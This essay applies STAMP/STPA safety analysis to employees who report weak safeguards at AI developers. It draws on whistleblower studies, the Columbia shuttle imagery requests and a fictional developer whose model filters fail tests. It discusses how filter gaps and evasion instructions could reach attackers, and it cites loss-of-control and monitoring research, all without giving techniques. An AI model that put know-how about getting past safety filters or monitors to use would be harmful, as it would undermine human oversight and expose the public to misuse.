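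Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, Hashim and colleagues write, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress had passed the draft on 4 December 2026, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028, more than 22 months after the letter. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI, plausible within two years. If they are right, most of the law might take effect just before those two years ended, or after.

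The executive branch can act faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These audits might reveal dangers earlier, but they are not the international tools the signatories asked for.

The signatories had anticipated some of this delay and asked for tools before anyone needed them, much as a feedforward controller acts before a disturbance arrives. If governments build a way to verify a slowdown before one is needed, they will be able to respond faster when somebody raises the alarm. The letter could therefore be worthwhile even if it never changes a particular release, but its benefit would be hard to observe until an emergency.

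### What 30 whistleblower cases show about time

At least 67% of the individual whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. The average gap between discovery and first report was less than a year in the 25 cases with data. That gap includes becoming convinced, taking advice and making the report, but not the time taken to notice the wrongdoing or the wait for a response.

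A year is a coarse unit for measuring reporting delays in AI. For a hazard that doubles every four months, the equation allows 5.8 months. Someone who reports after 11 months has taken nearly twice that long, but still counts as reporting within a year.

Many whistleblowers also had to report more than once. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last reports. An earlier study of British whistleblowers found a similar move towards outsiders, and Beri and Baker describe whistleblowing as a long process that often includes several unsuccessful attempts. Each new recipient adds another round of transmitting and responding. An employee who reports to a manager and later to a regulator may therefore take much longer to get a result than one who goes to the regulator first, although the manager might have solved the problem in a day.

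In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event. Of these, 19 had a known end date, and the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. The average was about seven years, and two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. These figures include the time before anyone discovered the wrongdoing, so they do not show how long a report took to work. They also do not show whether the report ended the wrongdoing.

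The sample probably makes whistleblowing look quicker than it is, because Beri and Baker included only people who succeeded in raising their concerns. Wrongdoing presumably continues for longer when a report has no effect. But the cases are also famous, and a scandal may become famous partly because it lasted for decades, which would make whistleblowing look slower. Thirty cases are too few to tell which bias is larger.

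How soon a warning has an effect also depends on the recipient's capacity to process it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite critics who put the team that sorts them at 30 to 50 people, which would mean at least about 500 tips per person a year. An AI regulator with a similar backlog might not read a clear warning until it was too late to act, even if the warning arrived in time.

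These delays are easier to tolerate in fraud cases than in some AI cases. Stopping a fraud in its third year still prevents later losses. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can copy them that day, and reporting it a week later cannot remove those copies.

### Why the November 2023 threat was fast

The cases compare as follows:

| Case | From trigger to employee action | From action to the first answer | From action to a change in the process |
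|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | 3 days after Altman's dismissal | 1 day | 2 days, when Altman was back in his job |
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | About a month after the press revealed the contract | About 2 months | About 11 months, when the contract was due to lapse |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, though work on it may have begun earlier | Same day, from OpenAI and Anthropic | No law after 129 days |
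| Beri and Baker's 30 cases, 1978–2020 | A year or less in at least 67% of cases | Unknown | Unknown, but continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about 3 years in total |

The OpenAI staff in November 2023 spent very little time on any of the five parts. The board announced the dismissal publicly, so they had no hidden danger to notice. They needed no test results to become convinced, only an opinion about the dismissal. About 770 people at one company had to coordinate, and many of their managers agreed with them. The directors who received the letter could meet the demand themselves by reversing a three-day-old decision. Because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, the directors also risked losing most of the company's employees if they delayed for long.

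The July 2026 signatories worked for rival companies and wanted something that did not yet exist. The US government would have to develop it with other governments, some of which might not want it, so it could not happen in two days, however many people signed.

An objection to a dangerous release falls between these cases. As in November 2023, a few people inside the company can grant the demand, perhaps in an afternoon. But the evidence is often a test result that few employees can see, which lengthens every part of the delay before the response. The OpenAI staff moved quickly partly because they did not wait to learn why the board had dismissed Altman. Staff who acted on a test result without waiting to understand it might stop a safe model, and managers would then have good reason to ignore their next warning.

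## How existing control diagrams have shown employees

Some published control diagrams show employees as a label on an arrow, one lists them as a controller, and others leave them out. An analyst studying a company is more likely to notice that staff who want to stop a dangerous release need evidence, allies and time if the control diagram includes employees.

### Whistleblowers and unions in Leveson's general diagram

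Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry has two labels for employees who try to constrain their own company. "Whistleblowers" appears on the arrow from company management up to the regulators, in both the product development and operation columns. The other labels on these arrows are mostly for documents, such as certification information, maintenance reports and accident reports. "Unions" appears one level above company management, in a box with government agencies, industry and user associations, insurers and courts.

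When whistleblowers appear in a control diagram as a label on an upward arrow, they are shown as a source of feedback. They tell the regulator something about the company, and the regulator decides what to do about it. This fits an engineer who reports a falsified test to an aviation authority, but not a researcher who warns the press or colleagues, because the arrow ends at the regulators. The arrow also doesn't show what whistleblowers know, what they want or whether anybody answers them.

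The arrow also oddly starts at company management. Management produces most of the other items on it, but people often go to a regulator because they expect management to withhold the information. The arrow therefore combines two channels that fail for different reasons. Managers may hide a bad result to protect a launch date, while an employee may keep quiet for fear of dismissal. A regulator that hears from both can compare their accounts.

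In Leveson's account of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, an indicator showed that power had reached a valve, and operators wrongly concluded that the valve had moved. A company's statement that it has completed a safety review is similar feedback, because it confirms that the review took place but not that anyone fixed the problems it found. An employee who works on the safeguards may know whether anyone did.

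Unions have authority over management only on matters that a union contract covers, but their position in the diagram implies a broader authority. The arrow down from their box is labeled with regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties and case law, but not with the union demands and collective bargaining that Leveson's text also mentions. The feedback is incomplete too. The box receives reports from company management, but a union can also learn a great deal from members who work several levels further down. A diagram of a particular company would need an arrow from those members to their union.

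An analyst who copies the general diagram for an AI developer will have nowhere to put non-union staff who petition their chief executive. The diagram's upward arrows inside the company carry routine items such as problem reports, risk assessments and change requests. Leveson says that each system needs its own model, so these are gaps for the analyst to fill rather than errors in the diagram.

### The Columbia imagery requests

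The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows what a diagram of official channels can leave out. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank. According to NASA (2013), the piece was up to 27 inches long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. The launch films did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so engineers wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

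There was an official way to get such pictures. A request should have gone from the Mission Evaluation Room, which supplied engineering support, to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, and then to the Flight Dynamics Officer, who was responsible for approaching the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests, all of which took other routes:

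| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed the launch films | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | On 22 January Hale called a Defense Department representative, who was not the designated contact, and asked mission operations to make the request official |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, whose staff were worried | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a Defense Department office and said that he was only gathering information |
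| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack wrote back the next day that the shuttle's engineering office was not asking for outside pictures |

NASA cancelled the request on the morning of 22 January, within 90 minutes of making it, when the military had already begun to prepare. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had probably heard about the calls from Austin and then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None knew of one. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

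The investigators call White's request to Austin informal but Rocha's email formal, although the email also went outside the mission's chain of command. Their distinction does not depend on whether the sender was an engineer or a manager. Rocha's team chose that route largely because managers from the mission chain had taken little part in its work. Partly as a result, shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers wanted, not something the flight needed. An analyst therefore has to record both whether a message was formal and whether its route led to the person who could decide.

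Managers also worked outside the rules. The investigators' executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, lists among the causes "an informal chain of command" that had developed outside the organisation's rules. For example, a senior manager in mission operations said that nobody had told his directorate to ask for photographs, although the agreement with the military gave that job to the Flight Dynamics Officer. A diagram with dashed lines only for the engineers would make NASA's management look more orderly than it was.

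The Debris Assessment Team had no clear place on an official diagram either. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a reporting line to programme managers, but nobody gave the group that status. The team had to assess the damage but had no authority to order the pictures it needed, and no manager in the shuttle programme was responsible for its work.

If an analyst drew only the official channels, the diagram would contain none of the three requests, and the analyst would conclude, as Ham did, that nobody had asked. If the analyst added the real contacts as dashed sideways links (Page to Hale, White to Austin, Rocha to Shack, and then Hale and Austin to the military), the diagram would show that the engineers' concern reached the people who could take the pictures. It would also show that no link carried an explanation of Ham's decision back to the engineers.

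Without that link, the team took the cancellation as a final refusal. According to NASA slides on the debris assessment, the denials confused its members and started rumours. A contractor manager told the team's other leader that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory" need for them. But Rocha had already written that without better pictures it would be hard even to set limits on the problem, so the engineers needed pictures to show that the need was mandatory.

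In STAMP terms, the engineers were asking for a sensor. Their requests look more like feedback about the quality of their own analysis than like control actions, because they did not try to change the flight. Hale's call is harder to classify because it led the military to start work without Ham's authorisation. He briefly acted as a controller of the imaging, until Ham, who had the authority, overruled him.

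Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld (2004), in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, analyse the accident from a system safety perspective but do not draw a control structure. They report that safety engineers at most NASA centres had only a "dotted line" relationship to the projects they were supposed to check, and that the projects bought their services. They argue that such a structure can give a false sense of security because it still exists on paper after its influence has gone, a warning that also applies to anyone drawing a control structure. They want safety staff to have a direct link to decision-makers, independence from project managers and channels to most parts of the organisation.

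### Reporting employees in a model of an AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further than Leveson's general diagram by listing employees as a controller. The analysts first wrote a description of how a generic AI developer is meant to work, based on companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards, and on laws such as California's SB 53. They then applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for identifying the controllers, control actions and feedback in such a description and recording what is missing.

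The resulting model has fifteen controllers. Five are AI systems, such as an automated code reviewer, four are parts of the infrastructure, such as access controls, and six are human roles. One of the human roles is "reporting employees", meaning anyone on the staff who can report worrying behaviour by a model through an internal or anonymous channel. The rows that matter most for them are these:

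| Row | Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-16 | Reporting employees | Report worrying model behaviour by internal chat or an anonymous channel | Incident response | Their own observations; "no return channel specified" |
| T-17 | Safety oversight and incident response | Decide how intensively to investigate and how to respond | Incident response | Employees' reports, cases that human auditors escalate and perhaps automated checks |
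| T-19 | Executive safety officer | Decide on scaling, such as which capability levels to allow | Governance decisions | Absent |
| T-20 | Executive safety officer | Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Deployment decision | Absent |
| T-21 | Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model | Deployment decision | Absent |
| T-22 | Absent | Report safety incidents to the regulator | Governance decisions | The incident itself |

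Reporting employees act on the company's incident response process. Their report can start an investigation, but the table has no row in which they act on the model itself or on the decision to release it. The incident-response staff then decide how seriously to take the report. By the tests for control, this is narrow control at best, and it is narrower still because, without a return channel, employees cannot compare the company's response with what they wanted.

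The same report is a control action in one row and feedback in the next, because an arrow's meaning depends on whose loop the analyst is looking at. The employee sends the report to get an investigation started, and the incident-response staff use it to learn what has happened. The human auditors who escalate cases also appear both ways, but their job is to review a regular supply of cases, while employees report whatever they happen to see. Both count as controllers because the model's format requires a controller in every row, so the label is little evidence of how much either can control.

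"No return channel specified" means only that public documents don't describe one; companies may still reply. Covered employees who use SB 53's anonymous channel, for example, must get monthly updates. An analyst could therefore draw a return arrow for these employees and omit it for everyone else, showing a difference in treatment that a single box for "reporting employees" hides.

The row also combines two kinds of complaint. The analysts describe the developer as having channels for reporting worrying behaviour by an AI model and a separate anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance, meaning breaches of the company's own rules. In their control model, both carry reports about the behaviour of AI systems. But a report that an agent deleted files and a report that executives skipped a required test concern different controlled processes, and the people who handle the second may work for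 the accused executives. Separate rows would let an analyst ask who receives each kind of report.

The governance rows, which are based on public information, show no path from an employee's report to a decision to pause a model or stop scaling. Incident-response staff can reverse the effects of an incident, deploy patches, change how the company trains its models, pass the incident on to researchers or make a public statement. Pausing a model has a separate row, for which the public documents name no controller. The executive safety officer decides on scaling but has no specified feedback from employees or anyone else. The analysts acknowledge that a company may well have filled these gaps internally.

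The model also stops at the company's boundary and has no row for an employee who writes to California's Attorney General, signs an open letter, resigns or refuses a task. The analysts use whistleblowers' accounts only later, when they check whether the structure works as described and mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. These verdicts do not change the model. This rule usefully keeps a company's stated intentions separate from evidence about its conduct, but it also means that a whistleblower can supply proof that a control has failed and the model will not show how that proof got out.

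The STPA diagram in the same paper leaves out reporting employees altogether. Its three controllers are a safety and security oversight body, a software engineer and an AI coding agent that changes the company's code. The engineer can shut down an instance of the agent, give it instructions and change its permissions, but has no control action for reporting to the oversight body. The third step of STPA covers only the control actions on the diagram, so the analysis cannot list an engineer's late or missing report as unsafe. In one loss scenario, a controller knows the safe action but faces personal or organisational consequences for taking it. The paper applies this scenario to shutdowns and permission changes, but it would fit an engineer who is afraid to report equally well.

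The omission probably reflects the level of detail. The analysts kept the STPA diagram simple enough to work through, and they acknowledge that what counts as a controller is a matter of judgement on which analysts would plausibly differ. The same team included reporting employees in one model and left them out of another, though both covered the same kind of company.

### Informal influence in two other studies

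*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* comes closer to showing informal influence, though by outsiders rather than employees. The paper examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The researchers drew a first diagram from the city's public register of algorithms and other documents. Six people then corrected and extended it in workshops: two municipal officials, two staff of the municipal Ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints, and two members of civil society organisations. Sideways lines on the final diagram show flows of information.

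The civil society organisations have no formal authority over the city, but they try to influence people who do, for example through policy briefs and public campaigns that create political pressure. The researchers nevertheless include them in the hazard analysis. One unsafe control action the researchers list is that these organisations cannot challenge Avola on technical grounds, because the city's assessment of the tool did not report its error rates. The analysis treats a group without authority as a safeguard whose failure can contribute to a loss. An analyst could write a similar entry for AI researchers who cannot object to a release because they have not seen the test results.

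The study has no equivalent for the city's own staff. Caseworkers appear as formal controllers with the final say on each application. One participant pointed out that they may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any decision that departs from Avola's recommendation, which would make this authority hard to use. The text does not describe what a caseworker could do about a faulty tool beyond the individual case, such as complaining jointly with colleagues or going to the press. This may be partly because none of the eight participants was a caseworker. Participants tended to add the parts they knew to the map. The municipal officials added political bodies, and the civil society staff added complaint channels.

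*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers less of the organisation, modelling a single loop in which a human controller operates a system that contains AI. The controller might be one or more employees of the company that provides the system, but they appear only in their official role. The researchers leave management and regulation out of their detailed analysis, except to note that these layers can affect the safety constraints the controller works with.

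The researchers also set aside secondary controllers, which belong to other systems and try to control the same process. A group of staff who try to hold up a deployment would resemble such a controller, although they belong to the same company. The other category that might fit an insider acting outside an official role is "control-subverting" people, but the researchers' example is malevolent people, and an employee who refuses to run an unsafe test would fit the category badly. An analyst using these categories would need another one for people who interfere with a process to keep it safe.

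### System dynamics as a complement

Even a carefully drawn control diagram shows which channels exist but not how much people use them or how that use changes. System dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities affect one another over time, can show some of this. The modeller connects variables with arrows and marks each arrow plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. With equations added, the model can run as a simulation, which a control structure cannot do.

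Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld use a simple model of this kind for *Columbia*, with three main variables: safety, complacency and success in meeting the launch schedule. Pressure to perform raises the launch rate, and success in meeting the schedule raises expectations, which adds to the pressure. Budget cuts, pressure and complacency all reduce safety efforts, and complacency grows as the organisation fixes problems. Accidents usually take a while to happen, so the cuts seem harmless and managers feel free to make more. One remedy they suggest is to have outsiders enforce safety standards, so that schedule and budget pressure cannot weaken them.

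Employees are not a variable in this model, but an analyst could add their willingness to report. Suppose that 50 people at a company each report one concern per quarter, and that a fifth of those still reporting stop after every quarter in which nobody answers. After a year without answers, the number of reports per quarter would fall from 50 to about 20. A manager who judges safety by the number of reports would see an improvement of about 60%, although the hazards are the same. The control diagram would not show this decline, because it would still have an arrow from employees to management.

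The two models could be linked through such quantities. The control diagram would show where a report goes, and the dynamic model would estimate how many reports arrive and how long they wait for an answer. However, the figures in the example are invented, and companies seldom publish how many concerns staff raise or what happens to them. For now, a dynamic model is therefore more useful for finding feedback loops that make silence worse than for predicting how many people will speak up. It also tracks totals, not individual actions, so it could not have shown that White called Austin or that Ham did not ask Rocha's team.

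The table compares these options with two others. Showing whistleblowers as a *sensor of a regulator* would mean redrawing Leveson's label to give them their own arrow to the regulator, separate from management's reports. A *written note* is text beside the diagram, like the loss-of-control study's remark about the effects of management and regulation.

| Representation | Where it appears or could appear | What it keeps | What it loses |
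|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback arrow | Leveson's label for whistleblowers; employees' reports to incident response in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | Who receives the information, and the fact that the recipient decides | What employees want, what they do not know, and any demand or threat |
| Separate controller | Reporting employees in the same paper | Employees' goal, process model and control actions, so that an analyst can ask how each action could be unsafe or why no reply comes back | The difference between influence and authority, unless the analyst marks it; it can also make a temporary group look permanent |
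| Horizontal information link | The sideways lines in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*; the *Columbia* requests | Contact between people who do not command one another, including routes around the official chain | Pressure, since a threat to resign looks the same as a friendly call |
| Sensor of a regulator | A redrawing of Leveson's diagram | Independence from management's reports, so that the regulator can compare the two | Everything that staff do inside the company, and every audience except the regulator |
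| Written note | The remark on higher layers in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | Motives, exceptions and context, without crowding the diagram | A systematic check, because STPA works through the control actions on the diagram and can pass over the note |
| Linked system dynamics model | The *Columbia* model by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, if an analyst joined it to a control diagram | Changes over time, such as growing fear, complacency and delay | Who told whom; it also needs figures that companies seldom publish |

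## A worked analysis with employees as a controller

An analyst can try out the separate-controller drawing on Wrenfield, a fictional AI developer with 600 employees. Wrenfield sells access to a model called W-4 and plans to release a stronger one, W-5, on Wednesday 31 March. Each model has a cyber filter, which blocks requests for help with attacks on computers, and a biology filter, which blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. Wrenfield's people, dates and test results are also fictional, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real developer.

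### Losses and hazards

The loss to prevent is serious harm to people outside Wrenfield, for example from a cyberattack or a disease outbreak that one of its models helped cause. The main hazard, H-1, is that Wrenfield releases a model, or keeps one on sale, with safeguards weaker than its capabilities require. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses a very similar hazard for models that a developer runs internally.

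Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. "Weaker than its capabilities require" needs a definition for the same reason. At Wrenfield, a filter is strong enough if it blocks at least 99% of a set of harmful test requests to the model it protects. The test has to use that model because engineers tuned both filters on W-4, and W-5 may give a dangerous answer to a question that W-4 could not answer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the same problem with monitoring inside a developer, where a model upgrade can suddenly create a gap because the monitors are still calibrated to the old model.

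Inverting H-1 gives Wrenfield's constraints. Wrenfield must not sell a model whose filters are too weak, and if it does, somebody must notice and either strengthen the filters or restrict the model. The paper adds a constraint for when harm has already happened, which requires Wrenfield to stop the model, audit what it did and keep it off sale until new tests show that the filters are strong enough. Staff are most useful for noticing weak filters, because they may see them before an executive does.

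### The control structure

Five groups can influence the release decision:

| Controller | What it can do about a release | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents and fine Wrenfield afterwards, but not stop a release | Wrenfield's published safety framework and its incident reports |
| Board | Order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | A risk report from the executives once a quarter |
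| Executives | Set the date and approve the release | Launch reports and a summary of the safety team's tests |
| Safety team | Choose the tests and record the results, though the executives may release a model that has failed | The test results |
| Staff without release authority | Report inside the company, write a public letter or resign | Whatever their own work shows them, and replies to their reports |

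In the diagram, the regulator is above the board, and the board is above the executives. A solid arrow runs from the executives down to the release decision. The safety team is below the executives and sends them its results. Height represents authority, and staff have no formal authority over the release decision, so their box goes beside it, with a dashed arrow from the box to the decision. Safety team members who sign a public letter act as part of the group in the staff box.

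The diagram of the structure already shows a flaw. The safety team chooses the tests and a group of nine engineers runs the filters, but nobody is responsible for repeating every test when a new model arrives.

The staff's goal is that Wrenfield releases W-5 only after both filters have passed testing on W-5. Their process model must include what W-5 can do, the latest result for each filter, the release date, what the board knows and what became of earlier reports. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that the results of model evaluations feed into process models. Wrenfield's staff see these results on a page on the company's internal network. They learn the release date from a shared calendar, and they can only guess what the board knows.

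Staff also have a rough decision rule, which is to report a problem internally first, publish a letter if that fails, and resign if the letter fails too.

### How staff action can be unsafe

Each entry in the table of unsafe control actions needs five parts: who acts, which of four kinds of error they make, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, "staff (who) do not send (kind) an internal report (action) while the biology filter is too weak for W-5 and the executives are preparing its release (context) [H-1] (hazard)".

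| Actuator | Missing when needed | Does harm when given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Staff do not report the weak biology filter while the executives are preparing the release [H-1] | Staff include working instructions for evading a filter in a report that hundreds of people can open [H-2] | Staff report the weak filter too late for anyone to check it before the release [H-1] | Staff stop pressing for an answer after an acknowledgement, while the filter is still weak [H-1] |
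| Public letter | Staff publish nothing after the executives have dismissed their report and told the board that all is well [H-1] | The letter quotes requests that get past a filter on a model already on sale [H-2]. The letter demands work on the cyber filter, which is sound, while the biology filter is weak [H-1] | Staff publish after the release, when customers can already misuse W-5 [H-1] | Staff end their campaign when the executives announce a review, before anyone has strengthened the filter [H-1] |
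| Mass resignation | Staff all stay when only the fear of losing them would make the executives delay [H-1] | The engineers who run the filters leave while models on sale depend on them [H-1] | Staff leave before giving the board evidence that only they can reach [H-1] | Leaving is a single act, so this applies only to the threat. Staff withdraw it in return for a promise, while the filter is still weak [H-1] |

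Two of the 13 entries do not fit the original hazard. A report or letter that explains how to evade a filter can help an attacker even if Wrenfield never releases W-5. Leveson and Thomas advise that an important unsafe action with no matching hazard may mean the analyst has missed one. The analyst therefore adds H-2, that people outside Wrenfield can obtain instructions for evading its safeguards.

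The column for actions that do harm when given is the easiest to overlook, because people who warn about danger seem to be on the side of safety. Suppose one of the nine filter engineers must always be on call, so each covers about 19 of the week's 168 hours. If six resign in protest, the other three must cover 56 hours each, and a filter that fails at night may stay broken until morning. The protest, meant to delay W-5, would then have made W-4, which customers already use, less safe.

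The table doesn't record whether the staff who write the letter are certain that the cyber filter is broken, because mistaken beliefs belong in the loss scenarios.

Analysts usually turn each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller by reversing it. For example, engineers can program the brake unit not to brake during a normal take-off. With employees, this works for only some unsafe actions. Wrenfield can forbid employees to put evasion instructions in a letter, and it can tell them to report weak filters, although each employee may leave the reporting to someone else. But nobody can require employees to resign when the executives would otherwise ignore them. Most of the constraints Wrenfield can enforce are on its own reporting channels, such as who receives a report and how soon that person must answer.

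### A letter about the wrong filter

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might happen, and even a small diagram can produce many. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* generated about 250 loss scenarios for three controllers, with help from a language model, and grouped them into about 30 types. The two scenarios for Wrenfield are therefore a small sample.

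The first explains how staff could campaign about a filter that works:

1. On Tuesday 2 March, the safety team tests the cyber filter on W-5. It blocks 180 of 200 harmful requests, or 90%, which is a failure. An engineer on another team sees the result and reports it to a manager.
2. On 4 March, the executives worry about leaks and restrict the results page to the launch team. The engineer gets no reply.
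3. The filter group repairs the cyber filter. On 11 March it blocks 199 of 200 requests and passes.
4. The engineer and other staff have seen only the failure. On 18 March, 150 of them publish a letter that asks Wrenfield to repair the cyber filter before it releases W-5.
5. The executives publish the new result. To reassure customers, they ask the safety team to repeat the cyber tests in front of outside experts, which takes until the end of the month.
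6. Nobody tests the biology filter on W-5. The safety team thinks the filter group has done it, and the filter group thinks the safety team has.
7. Wrenfield releases W-5 on 31 March with a biology filter that is too weak.

The staff's process model was out of date. Their information had been correct when they received it, but the process had since changed. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to also find out why feedback was bad, because nobody can prevent bad feedback without knowing its cause. In this case the feedback was bad because Wrenfield cut off the results page and the manager did not answer the report.

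An answer by 9 March, saying that a repair was under way, would probably have prevented the letter and left the safety team free for the second half of March. It would not have drawn attention to the biology filter. Access to the results page might have, because the page's row for that filter had no result for W-5. The letter could then have asked about the biology filter, which was the one that needed work.

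The mistake could also do damage later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a type of scenario in which a needless intervention makes people less likely to comply with a later, justified one. Wrenfield's executives have now refuted a public warning from their own staff, and they may pay less attention to the next one even if it is correct.

### A correct report that arrives too late

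In the other scenario, there is no letter, and the staff's beliefs are accurate throughout. The table follows one report through the five parts of the loop delay:

| Date | What happens | Part of the delay | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Wrenfield finishes W-5, and the biology filter is now too weak | The hazard window opens | |
| Tuesday 9 March | An engineer sees W-5 answer a question that the filter should have blocked | Noticing | 8 |
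| Friday 12 March | The engineer tries 100 harmful questions, and the filter blocks 85 | Becoming convinced | 3 |
| Monday 15 March | Two colleagues have checked the result, and the engineer reports it to their manager | Coordinating | 3 |
| Monday 22 March | The manager, who has to meet the launch date, passes the report to the compliance team | Transmitting | 7 |
| Wednesday 31 March | Wrenfield releases W-5 | The hazard window closes | |
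| Thursday 8 April | The safety team has confirmed the result, and the executives restrict W-5 | Response | 17 |

The delay is 38 days and the window is 30, so customers can misuse W-5 for eight days. The 17-day response is long but plausible if the safety team has other alerts. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system for internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months.

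If the engineer had been able to bypass the manager, the report would have reached the compliance team on 15 March, seven days earlier. The response would still have ended on 1 April, one day after the release. A faster channel is not enough here unless somebody also has the power to postpone the release while the safety team checks the report. If that person had read the report within two days and postponed the release on 17 March, the check could have taken as long as it needed.

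Wrenfield could miss this deadline while obeying the law. Suppose it is a large developer in California and SB 53 covers the engineer. The monthly update that the law requires might not arrive until 15 April. If Wrenfield had already shared the first quarter's reports with its directors, they might not see the engineer's report until 30 June, three months after the release.

### Requirements

Each scenario leads to two requirements. Leveson and Thomas also recommend looking for *leading indicators*, which are warning signs that an assumption behind a safety measure is no longer true. The last column gives one for each requirement:

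| Requirement | Scenario it comes from | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever receives a report must answer within five working days, with the latest test result or a statement that there is none | The letter about the wrong filter | A report has gone unanswered for longer |
| Reporters must keep the access they had when they reported until the company closes the report | The letter about the wrong filter | A reporter loses a permission or has to change projects while the report is open |
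| Staff must be able to report past their line managers | The late report | Reports still spend days with a manager first |
| A named person must have the power to postpone a release until the tests are finished | The late report | In a practice run, a report fails to stop a mock release within two working days |

Each warning sign needs someone to watch for it and an agreed response. Leveson and Thomas note that people tend to avoid or explain away bad news that conflicts with other pressing goals, so it helps to decide on the response before the sign appears. Wrenfield should also check all four signs whenever it finishes a new model, because old test results no longer apply.

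The *reply deadline* addresses a common complaint about reporting systems. Leveson and Thomas write that reports can seem to disappear into a black hole, and that people then stop using the official channel or go around it. They recommend acknowledging a report immediately and explaining later what the company did about it. With a deadline, staff also know when to try another route. Katyal describes a model of whistleblowing in which employees report internally first, but may reasonably go outside once the internal process fails to respond.

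The *route past line management* follows from a principle in Leveson and Thomas that decision-makers need direct links to people with safety information. Information passed up a chain of command may be lost or altered, sometimes deliberately because of schedule or budget pressure. But when people take a problem straight to the person who can fix it, they may get a quick repair while the underlying cause remains. Wrenfield therefore needs to record these reports. Otherwise, the engineer's finding would lead to a better biology filter but still leave nobody responsible for repeating the tests on W-6.

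The *named recipient* needs knowledge as well as power. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that a government office that receives a report about a dangerous model must be able to understand it, test whether it is true and work out what to do. California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert for this reason. The same three abilities matter inside a company. At Wrenfield, the recipient also needs a deputy, because a two-week holiday could use up most of the time that was left on 15 March. The power to postpone needs a limit too, or one false alarm could hold up a release indefinitely. For example, the recipient could postpone a release by up to 14 days, after which the board would have to approve any extension.

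*Preserved access* is the hardest of the four to provide. A company may have good reasons to restrict test results, and an employee under investigation for theft should not keep access to model weights just because they filed a report. California's law, according to the text on FindLaw, lets a covered employee ask a court for temporary relief after retaliation, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. But the engineer in the late-report scenario had only 16 days between the report and the release, which leaves a court little time to act.

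This requirement also conflicts with anonymity. Beri and Baker conclude that whistleblower programmes work better when people can report anonymously, but Wrenfield cannot protect the access of someone it cannot identify. One solution is to leave everyone's permissions on the project unchanged while a report is open, unless there is evidence of misuse. Beri and Baker also recommend that potential whistleblowers have access to advice, and an adviser could have asked the 150 signatories how old their test result was.

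### The same reports drawn as feedback

The alternative diagram removes staff as a controller. An arrow from staff to the board, labeled "staff accounts of weak safeguards", replaces the dashed arrow to the release decision. The new arrow represents internal reports, public letters and whatever the directors learn when people resign. The control action to analyse is now the board's order to delay a release, which can be missing, unnecessary, late or withdrawn too soon.

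Leveson and Thomas expect such a change to make little difference, because the fourth step of STPA asks how missing or delayed feedback could lead to a hazard and so should catch what the third step no longer covers. Wrenfield gives a mixed result:

| Finding | Staff drawn as a controller | Staff accounts drawn as feedback to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Staff never report the weak filter, or give up after a promise | Found as an action that is missing or stops too soon | Survives as feedback that never arrives or stops, which the board may take as good news |
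| The report, letter or evidence comes too late | Found as a late action | Survives as delayed feedback |
| The letter is about the wrong filter | Found as an action that does harm | Survives as incorrect feedback |
| The filter engineers resign | Found as an action that does harm | Vanishes |
| A report or letter spreads ways to evade a filter | Found as an action that does harm | Vanishes |
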